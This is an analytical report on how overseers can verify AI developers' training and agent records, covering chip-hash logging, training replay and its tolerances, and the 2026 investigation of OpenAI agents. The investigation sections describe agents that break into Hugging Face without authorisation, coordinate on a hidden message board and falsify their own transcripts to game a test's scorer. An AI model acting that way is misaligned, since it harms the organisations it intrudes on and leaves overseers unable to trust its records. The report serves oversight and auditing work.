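| AAL-1, limited | Queries to the model over a few weeks, and the company's own statements | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models and safety records over several years | Collusion, compromised monitoring equipment |
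| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, hardware attestation, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

One very uncertain estimate is that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the same source described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible.

Charnock and colleagues have a separate scale that describes what an evaluator may see at three levels of access, from querying a model to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information about it. An evaluator with the deepest access to one model could still have little assurance about a company that runs a dozen others.

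Losing access to logs would usually move an overseer from AAL-2 to AAL-1, because it would again have to take the developer's word for much of what happened. It may keep a higher level for some claims, such as one about total computation, so it helps to give each entry in the register its own level. Readers may then take too much comfort from the strong entries. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company by its best-behaved system, and the international auditing standard generally forbids a clean opinion on one item in a report that disclaims an opinion on the whole. The level of an overall conclusion should therefore be no higher than that of the weakest claim it depends on.

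### What a refusal reveals

An overseer must also decide whether to treat the refusal as evidence. It could presume nothing, presume the worst, or withhold approval until the developer proves its case. These policies can be compared by how they would affect two developers who refuse to open the same kind of transcripts, one to keep secret a working method for making a pathogen and the other to hide break-ins by its agents.

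An overseer who presumes nothing about missing records is fair to a developer withholding pathogen records but rewards one hiding break-ins, because a missing result does the developer less damage than a bad one. Even a sympathetic reader has to presume something about what was left out. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) took a moderately positive view of Anthropic's August disclosures, provided that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

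Presuming the worst removes that reward and gives developers with good results a reason to show them. But it also treats an honest developer as dangerous unless it hands over material it is right to protect. Brundage and colleagues limit the policy to refusals "without adequate justification" and want independent arbitration of disputes. They cite the international and American auditing standards as precedents for adverse inferences, but those standards support the policy less than they imply. Under the international standard, an auditor needs sufficient evidence of serious errors to issue an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts are wrong. If a company refuses access, the auditor issues a qualified opinion, declines to give an opinion or withdraws from the audit, and may also become more alert to fraud.

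The reason for a refusal matters because honest developers may also refuse access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 developers have something to hide and nine of those 10 refuse access. Suppose also that 27 of the 90 honest developers refuse for security reasons. Then 9 of the 36 developers that refuse, or 25%, are hiding something. An overseer who knows only that a developer has refused therefore has good reason to investigate further, but little basis for accusing it of hiding something.

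Now the overseer offers all 36 a safer route, in which a security-cleared reviewer reads the records on the developer's premises and takes nothing away. If 80% of those with something to hide still refuse, but only 5% of the honest ones do, the chance that a developer who refuses has something to hide rises to 7.2 in 8.55, or about 84%. The second refusal is much stronger evidence because the offer removes the innocent explanation. This works only if the offer addresses the developer's stated reason for refusing. A cleared reviewer would not solve a problem of legal privilege, for example.

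Withholding approval seems the best general policy because the overseer does not have to guess the developer's motive. The overseer states that the developer has not shown the model to be safe, and leaves the developer to find an acceptable way to show it. The developer with the pathogen records loses some time arranging a secure review, while the one hiding break-ins gains nothing by waiting, as long as it needs the approval.

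Withholding approval often does not stop a developer from using a model. METR can withhold its endorsement but cannot stop a release. A requirement for approval before release would not affect Anthropic's Model 2, so a regulator would have to require approval before a model's first use inside the company.

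## Checking training records by repeating parts of the training

A developer that wants an overseer's approval will eventually have to open its training records. The hashes it submitted during the restriction cannot show that the records were originally accurate. The overseer can test their accuracy by replay, which means restarting the training from a saved checkpoint, repeating a short stretch and checking whether this reaches the next recorded checkpoint.

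### Shavit's scheme

A successful replay means little if the developer has handed over the records of some other run. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit therefore ties the records to the chips that did the work. His scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, the software built into each chip pauses it and copies the piece of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It also hashes the piece and keeps the hash where the chip's owner cannot change it. If the developer knew the moments in advance, it could swap in other weights just beforehand.
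2. The developer keeps a full record of each run, including the code, settings, random seed, data in order of use, and regular checkpoints. At this stage it gives the overseer only hashes of these.
3. The overseer picks chips at random from a register of who owns which chip and inspects them. It checks their serial numbers, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. For each logged hash, the developer identifies the run that produced it.
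5. A computer cluster that both sides trust loads the developer's files and confirms that they match the hashes. It restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the logged moment and repeats the training up to that moment. If the result is close enough to the logged piece of weights, the cluster reports a pass.

The overseer can run agreed programs on the cluster without seeing the data or the weights, for example to check whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks.

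Shavit also calculates how many chips the overseer must inspect. Suppose a forbidden stretch of training used *n* of the developer's *C* chips for *T* days, and each chip logged *f* hashes a day on average. A randomly chosen chip then holds evidence of that stretch with probability

*q* = (*n* / *C*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*))

and at least one of *s* chips holds it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*.

Suppose a rule forbids the developer with 20,000 chips from the worked compute account to train beyond 10^25 FLOP, but it secretly continues for another 10^25 FLOP over 30 days. Even with chips running at full speed, this extra training takes about 3,860 of them, or 19% of the fleet. If chips log a hash every ten days on average, 95% of these chips will have logged at least one, so *q* is about 18%. An overseer who inspects 12 chips has a 91% chance of finding evidence. Hashes from the first 10^25 FLOP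 would not help, because a permitted run would have produced them too.

An overseer needs more inspections when the fleet of chips is larger or the training run is smaller. Shavit calculates that, for a fleet of 100,000 chips, an overseer would need about 770 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, it would need about 24,000. Using fewer chips for longer lowers a developer's chance of being caught by less than 5%.

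These figures depend on a complete register of chips, and on logging software that an owner cannot disable without leaving visible damage. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the security features this requires. He also had no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, so he expected to exempt some chips. The guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer allowed the overseer to monitor.

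The figures also give only the chance of finding a chip with evidence on it. To catch the developer, the overseer must then recognise a false training record, and researchers have shown that the proofs of training used in some earlier schemes could be forged. Shavit left a provably secure check as an open problem but suggested several partial defences. The developer could generate its starting weights from a public formula and commit to its settings and data order before training. The overseer could keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists similar constraints, such as a data order that the overseer can confirm was random.

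### How much to repeat

An overseer can replay records without special chips, but it must then rely on the developer to say which runs took place. Suppose the developer divides one run into 1,000 intervals with a checkpoint at each end, and the overseer repeats 30 of them at random. The formula for random checks of a sealed archive also applies here. If 1% of the intervals are false, the chance of selecting at least one is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. If 10% are false, it is about 96%.

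The overseer repeats about 3% of the original computation. For the 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP in the worked compute account, that would take 1,000 of the developer's chips about six weeks. To raise the 26% chance to 95%, the overseer would have to repeat about 260 intervals, or 26% of the computation.

As with a sealed archive, random checks are likely to miss a single misreported interval, and 30 repeats would have only a 3% chance of finding it. The overseer can improve its chances by also repeating intervals that look suspicious. Shavit suggests that the developer disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, which would help the overseer choose them.

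The developer must not know which intervals the overseer will repeat until it has committed to all of them. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) selects the intervals using a random value that does not exist until after the commitment. Storage is also a serious problem, because 1,000 full checkpoints of 14 terabytes each would take up 14 petabytes. To reduce it, the trainer commits to one batch of checkpoints at a time, learns which intervals the overseer has drawn, and deletes the checkpoints that are not needed to repeat them. This cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in tests. The total number of draws should not be fixed, because a developer that had already seen all 30 would know that nobody was going to check the rest of the run.

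Nguyen and colleagues tested several statistical detectors that look for anomalies in training logs, an approach that would spare an overseer the computation needed to repeat training. None of the detectors could distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones, but repeating part of the training caught the fabricated runs. Their networks had at most 500,000 parameters, so the results are limited evidence of how well repetition would work on a frontier model. However, a frontier developer would presumably be at least as good at writing a plausible log.

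### Why repeated training rarely matches exactly

Even when a developer has reported a training run honestly, repeating it rarely gives exactly the same result, because computers round numbers and the rounded total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they also perform many more additions.

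The order of those additions can change from one run to the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, traces much of the problem to parts of a chip that add their results to a shared total in no fixed order. Different chip models also group additions differently. Some AI models send each word fragment to a few specialised subnetworks, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of subnetwork can depend on what else the system is processing. Each small difference affects the next update to the weights, so the weights in two runs gradually diverge.

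Incomplete records make repetition harder still. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the training of a 150-million-parameter model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 had not published the training settings with the model, so the researchers recovered them from its scripts. They had decided beforehand to accept a 1% difference in a measure of how well the models predicted text, but the largest difference was 4.7% partway through training and 2.0% at the end. Repeating a short interval from a full checkpoint is easier for an overseer because differences have much less time to build up.

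A developer can remove most of the drift by forcing its chips to add numbers in a fixed order. DeepSeek says it did this for V4 with "minimal performance overhead". *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports larger slowdowns elsewhere, with one method for getting identical answers from a model reducing throughput by about 61.5% and a later version by about 34%. Even with a fixed order, exact repetition requires the same type of chip and the same software. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to relax that requirement by letting an auditor reproduce a graphics chip's rounding on an ordinary processor.

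### Setting a tolerance

If exact repetition is impractical, the overseer has to decide how large a difference to accept. If the tolerance is too tight, honest developers will fail, and if it is too loose, a dishonest one can hide changes. The usual approach is to repeat honest training on several kinds of chip, measure the differences, and set the tolerance somewhat above the largest difference.

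In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on four models: the language model Qwen3-4B, the text classifier BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured honest differences on ten types of graphics chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They compared gradients, the adjustments that training would make to each weight next, rather than the weights themselves. They also looked at the whole spread of differences, because an average can hide a large change to a few weights.

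The researchers set each tolerance from the first 100 training steps and tested it on the next 3,000 honest steps. At worst, the check wrongly rejected 0.433% of those steps. They then tripled the tolerance and tested four kinds of cheating: skipping a tenth of each batch of data, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. The check caught every altered interval it examined and rejected no honest ones.

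In a harder test, a cheat who knew the tolerance tried to push the model towards chosen wrong answers without exceeding it. For each of three models, the researchers picked 100 correct predictions that were especially easy to change. The cheat changed none of them while staying within the tolerance, compared with 86% in Qwen3-4B and all of them in BERT-large and ResNet-152 when there was no check.

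The overseer's choice of measurement matters too. A simpler check, based on the overall distance between two sets of weights, also stopped the cheat in Qwen3-4B when each interval was one step long. With intervals of 2,000 steps, honest drift was larger, so the tolerance had to be looser and the cheat succeeded every time. In a separate experiment, manipulation succeeded on all ten targets in both ResNet-152 and Qwen3-4B but changed each model's overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. An overseer who only ran standard tests on the finished model would probably have missed it.

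These error rates apply only to the intervals that the overseer repeats, and the chance of at least one error can grow with the number of checks. A tolerance that Su and colleagues set on one dataset wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest intervals from another. At that rate, and if errors are independent, an honest developer would have a 28% chance of failing at least one of 30 checks. An overseer should therefore treat a single failure as a reason to repeat the interval, not as proof of fraud. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes repeating each step several times and judging the median difference, so that one unusual result does not determine the verdict.

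OVIG has not been tested near frontier scale. The main language-model tests adjusted 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, and one test of honest runs adjusted about a billion. A trillion-parameter model has about 40,000 times as many weights as the main tests adjusted. The tests also covered only additional training of existing models, not training from scratch. The researchers estimated from measurements on one consumer graphics card that checking would add 14.3% to the cost of a million-step run if five checkers each repeated 5% of it. A frontier run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, which creates more opportunities for drift.

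The method also requires the trainer to set the whole procedure beforehand and follow it. Frontier developers may change settings mid-run, for example after a fault, so they would have to commit to each change as they made it.

### Where to run the replay

OVIG gives the checkers the training data, which a frontier developer is unlikely to accept. There are three main ways to repeat parts of the training without giving the overseer the data or the weights.

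A neutral cluster, as in Shavit's scheme, is the simplest option in principle. It has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, so the developer's files cannot leave with the results. A third party could run it, or the developer and the overseer could run it together. It would have to be large, since a 14-terabyte checkpoint alone would fill the memory of 175 Nvidia H100 chips. Shavit also suggests a separate cluster for each type of training chip, to avoid compatibility problems. Scher and Thiergart call infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", but they had rival governments in mind. A company and its regulator may find it easier to agree.

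Secure hardware would let the replay run on the developer's premises. However, the enclave in Google's Gemini test only ran a finished model, and repeating frontier training would require an enclave that spans many machines. Scher and Thiergart describe another option, a secure processor attached to each chip that compares the chip's memory with the work its owner has declared. In November 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

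The most private option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove that it performed a computation correctly without revealing anything else about it. The overseer can check the proof in less than a second, but the developer needs a long time to produce it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on the computing resources that two systems, Kaizen and ZKAudit, require. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work of producing a proof by proving only changes to a small set of weights added to an existing model.

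| System | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step of an image model with 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step of an image model with 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One training step of a small add-on to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A finished language model's score on a short text, for a model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

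At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps would take 102 days. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, which is a crude assumption, proving a single step of a trillion-parameter model would take nearly three years. Zero-knowledge proofs of frontier training are therefore impractical for now.

Liang and colleagues' system is much faster because it doesn't prove any training steps. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the overseer then chooses a test, and the developer proves how the checkpoint scored. During a restriction, an overseer could use this system to test a model it isn't allowed to see, but it would learn nothing about how the developer trained the model. The reported times are sums of separate measurements of the main components, not timings of a complete proof.

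### Undeclared runs

Replay can confirm only runs that the developer declared, so it cannot reveal an omitted one. The chip logs that Shavit proposes would help, because a logged hash that matches no declared run would show that something is missing. Without such logs, the overseer must rely on its compute account.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording what enters and leaves a data centre. Devices on the network cables would hash and timestamp all the traffic, and the developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This design would not require trusted chips, but it is still schematic.

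### Reinforcement learning with live tools

Replay is hardest in reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks. The developer cannot commit to that data in advance because it does not exist yet. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend his method of advance commitments to this kind of training. Neither OVIG nor SciCheck tested replay on reinforcement learning, which matters because the run that METR will examine at OpenAI uses it.

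The model's attempts are also sensitive to rounding. *Detent* (2026) explains that the software running a model changes its method of calculation depending partly on the batch of requests it is handling. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers in a different batch. If the difference changes one word, the rest of the attempt may change too. Engineers can prevent this, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that one group has made reinforcement learning fully reproducible by keeping the method of calculation constant.

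Even with fixed calculations, a replay can differ from the original run if the model uses live tools, because a web page may have changed or another program may respond differently. The developer can record each tool's response and supply the recording during the replay, as *NovaFabric* does when it reruns an agent's work. The overseer could then use the recorded attempts and rewards to repeat the updates to the weights, much as it would in ordinary training. It could also run the checkpoint on the same inputs to check whether the model would plausibly have made those attempts.

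The overseer would still not know whether the recorded responses were genuine. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* acknowledges that this kind of replay shows only that a result is consistent with the recording, not that the outside event occurred. If a tool reported that the model had broken into another company's server, the developer could replace the report with a harmless error message and train on that instead, and the replay would still match perfectly. To detect the substitution, the overseer would need a record from outside the training system, such as a network gateway's log or the other company's own records.

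## Checking agent and evaluation records: the Hugging Face investigation of 2026

An overseer usually can't rerun an agent's work and get the same result, so it has to check the agent's records against other evidence. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research tried to do this at OpenAI in summer 2026, after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied nearly everything they read and chose what to give them.

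In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began communicating through an improvised message board inside its systems. Many had impossible tasks because nobody could break in through the flaw they had to use. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

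### What OpenAI let the investigators examine

The two sides agreed on terms on 29 July. The investigators would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked them to include the last question.

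OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. By its account, a model first gained administrator access to the system behind the message board on 26 June, and the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators could not check whether the start date was right, because that was outside their remit. Their remit also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the company's safeguards, and its plans to fix the problem.

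They spent six days in OpenAI's offices and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model, which OpenAI called HPIM and which ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted HPIM, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

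The investigators were free to describe the scope and general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. OpenAI let them quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100. The investigators marked the passages they had to paraphrase and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they pointed out.

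### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators had planned a single visit of two days. They made three because the first records were not enough.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | What the set covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Searches for signs of intrusion | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same | Roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
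| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | Every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address | A little over 90% of activity on the board |

OpenAI had found the first transcripts by searching for terms such as Hugging Face's web addresses and the vulnerabilities the agents used. This is a sensible way to learn how an attack worked, but it cannot show how common any behaviour was. The search would probably miss agents that found the board and stayed out of the attack, as well as agents that did something harmful that nobody had thought to search for.

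On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data. OpenAI replied that collecting all of it would take substantial additional time, and the investigators agreed to continue with what they had as long as they could describe the gap clearly. They measured the gap during their second visit by drawing 100 messages at random from a separate copy of the board's contents. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the check on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Because the search missed some matches, this result suggested a true figure of roughly 30%.

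OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators' freedom to report the gap may well have helped bring this about, since OpenAI would otherwise have faced a public report that covered less than a third of the relevant activity.

The new selection rule did not depend on anyone's opinion about which agents had misbehaved, and the investigators could check its results against the board. They could also calculate rates. For example, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. That percentage would mean little if the agents had been selected for signs of intrusion.

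The larger set also changed what the investigators found. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If they had left after the planned two days, or even after four, they would have published without knowing that some of their evidence was false.

### Tracing 100 messages

Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, to measure how complete the larger set was. An AI agent then searched every transcript for the moment each message was written, and tried other methods if its first search failed.

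| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a system reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found a script that probably sent the message, but not when | 1 |
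| Found no agent | 1 |

These rows add up to 101, and the investigators count six messages in the middle four rows in their text, but the table has seven. This discrepancy is too small to matter for the estimates.

The investigators had transcripts from the agents behind all but one of the messages they searched for, so they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But they could find only 93 of the messages being written in those transcripts, so they estimated that the dataset had captured a little over 90% of that activity. The difference is activity by known agents during periods missing from their transcripts. An overseer can therefore have a transcript from every agent and still have no record of the most damaging actions.

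With a sample of 100, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from just under 95% to almost 100% for the first figure and from about 86% to 97% for the second. If 7% of the roughly 63,000 messages lack a matching action, that is about 4,400 messages, which could easily include a rare but important event.

The investigators separately estimated how much activity the resets had erased. Their calculation gave 7.5%, but they thought this was too high and settled on 3% to 4%, which fits the tracing results. OpenAI redacted the investigators' reasons for the adjustment, so readers have to take it on trust.

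Neither estimate covers messages that agents sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same system were on the board, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services. The sample could include only messages still on the board when OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

### Records that the agents had falsified

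Agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Their written reasoning suggests that they were trying to deceive the test's scoring program, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts, rather than human investigators.

The false entries the investigators found were all small tests and easy to recognise. But their search missed some cases they already knew about, so the true number is probably higher, and they could not rule out subtler falsification. The agents' raw reasoning was valuable for spotting false entries. In examples the investigators published, an agent ran such a test and then wrote in its reasoning that the test had worked. A separate search found no sign that agents had manipulated the reasoning itself. An overseer who received only a list of actions would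 have been much less likely to notice the false entries, even with tamper-evident logging, because the log would have preserved them as well.

Later deletion is harder to rule out. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages on the board but never saw one succeed, and they found no case in which an agent had changed its real transcript afterwards. However, OpenAI reported that by 19 July, agents had administrator permissions on the computers that ran the board. OpenAI copied the board's contents a day later, and the investigators had no transcripts from those last days. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, partly because the agents had little to gain. OpenAI could have made this judgement unnecessary by copying the board to a separate system every hour from the start.

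The investigators had less reason to doubt OpenAI's own handling of the transcripts. The company attested that it had not redacted them, and the investigators saw no evidence that it had.

### Missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, often because it had internet access it was not supposed to have. They estimated the times in between by counting the agent's steps.

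The investigators tested the method on about 139,000 known times by hiding each one in turn and estimating it from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. OpenAI also retrieved 20 exact times, which differed from the investigators' figures by a few minutes at most.

The known times tend to cluster, so this test mostly covers the places where the method works best. Where known times are sparse, or near the start or end of a transcript, an estimate can be off by hours, and the worst error in the test was about nine hours. Errors that large can reverse the apparent order of two events. For instance, the investigators could not be sure whether three agents that seemed to be the first to falsify records really were. A developer can avoid the need for these estimates by logging the time of every action as it happens.

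### Relying on AI analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators ran 12 searches across the full dataset for particular kinds of behaviour. For some of these, including one for attempts to evade security checks, they did not have time to read much of the final analysis.

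The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. An agent in the attack had submitted a malicious software change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst that reviewed the summary suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Hjalmar Wijk of METR described the AI analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

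About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model to report misconduct that copies of it had taken part in. They did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let that model process confidential transcripts.

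An overseer can at least measure how much its AI analysts miss by mixing in transcripts that people have already read and labelled. If these include 50 known cases of some behaviour and the analysts find 40, they are missing about a fifth of such cases. This matters because the investigators' first tracing exercise found only half as many authors as OpenAI's more thorough search of the same transcripts.

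Even so, the investigators said they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models and raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute between their first and third visits.

### Did the limits defeat the investigation's independence?

OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's report covers the full two months of the agents' activity, but in less depth, and calls the episode the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation. The two reports do not independently confirm each other, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work, and the investigators neither saw OpenAI's report beforehand nor checked its claims.

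Critics thought OpenAI had controlled too much of the investigation. The Indian Express article argued that the full story might still be unknown, because OpenAI had dictated the terms, limited the inquiry to the week of the attack and allowed only a few days on site. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, called the result "not exactly a complete study". It also wrote, about the assessments OpenAI announced in November, that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what was being examined.

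The investigators had already addressed much of this. They described OpenAI as very forthcoming, noted that it had shared a thousand or more unredacted transcripts, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. An OpenAI spokesperson stressed that the company had invited the researchers into its offices.

The investigators also admitted that they knew a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but this pressure exists whenever access is voluntary, and better data would not remove it.

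The critics have a stronger case against the limits on what the investigators could ask than against what they found. Within the agreed week, the investigators tested OpenAI's selection of records, showed that it was inadequate and obtained a better one. They also corrected an important part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The transcripts suggested that the agents were mainly looking for information about the scoring program. But the terms kept the investigators from asking questions that matter more for judging the next model: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their training had produced this behaviour.

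On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR listed what such an inquiry would need. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reported it, with what the investigators received.

| Access METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
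| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data, for example to see how often similar incidents occurred | None; training was out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that leave out parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes | None |

METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation is best understood as a narrower one. A fuller investigation would be possible later only if OpenAI kept the encrypted model and the training records intact, which the published terms do not require.

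### METR's later work at Anthropic

A developer can discover gaps in its own searches while preparing records for an outsider. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

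Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how much a search misses. The first stage would also have missed any misconduct that left no sign of internet access.

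The findings METR published about Anthropic that autumn concern other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses Anthropic's claims using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

METR had far more information for its November reports on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's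 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic made extensive redactions this time, which limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. METR could say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up AI development too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

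Anthropic's reviewers saw much less in October than in the other review, but a reader judging by the redactions alone would think the company had been more open in October. An evaluator should therefore describe what it had access to as well as what the company removed.

### An order for checking returned records

An overseer that regains access after a restriction will usually have more records than it has time to check. It should start with anything that could make its later checks unreliable. Suppose a developer's run register lists 5,000 evaluation runs during a six-month restriction, but the developer returns only 4,850 transcripts.

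1. **Reconcile the records with the register.** The overseer lists the 150 missing runs and asks the developer to account for each. Suppose it can document 130, mostly crashes, and cannot explain 20. The overseer also looks for transcripts with no entry in the register, and compares the register with chip hours in case some runs are missing from both. This comes first because no sample of the 4,850 transcripts can reveal what was in the other 150.
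2. **Draw a random sample.** People read 200 transcripts in full and score them again. If six have the wrong score, the error rate is about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. The overseer should also read transcripts that look suspicious, such as those that triggered alarms, but must leave them out of this calculation.
3. **Trace events across independent sources, in both directions.** To find missing records, the overseer looks in the transcripts for 100 entries from a log the agents could not alter, such as a network gateway's. To find false ones, it looks in that log for 100 network actions from the transcripts. Records held by another organisation are better still. Hugging Face said that it had cut off the agents on 13 July, for example, and the transcripts supported this. Its own forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions, which would be a good source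 for a larger check.
4. **Rerun selected tests.** The overseer chooses the tests that matter most to its conclusions and repeats them on the same version of the model, with the same tools and settings. It should compare success rates, because individual answers will vary. If the records show a 5% success rate and 15 of 100 new runs succeed, chance is a very unlikely explanation: a model with a true rate of 5% would do this less than once in 1,000 attempts. The cause could still be innocent, such as an update to the software under attack, so the developer should have an opportunity to explain.
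5. **Report the gaps.** The overseer states who selected the records and by what rule, how much of the analysis it left to AI, and which conclusions depend on material that readers cannot see.

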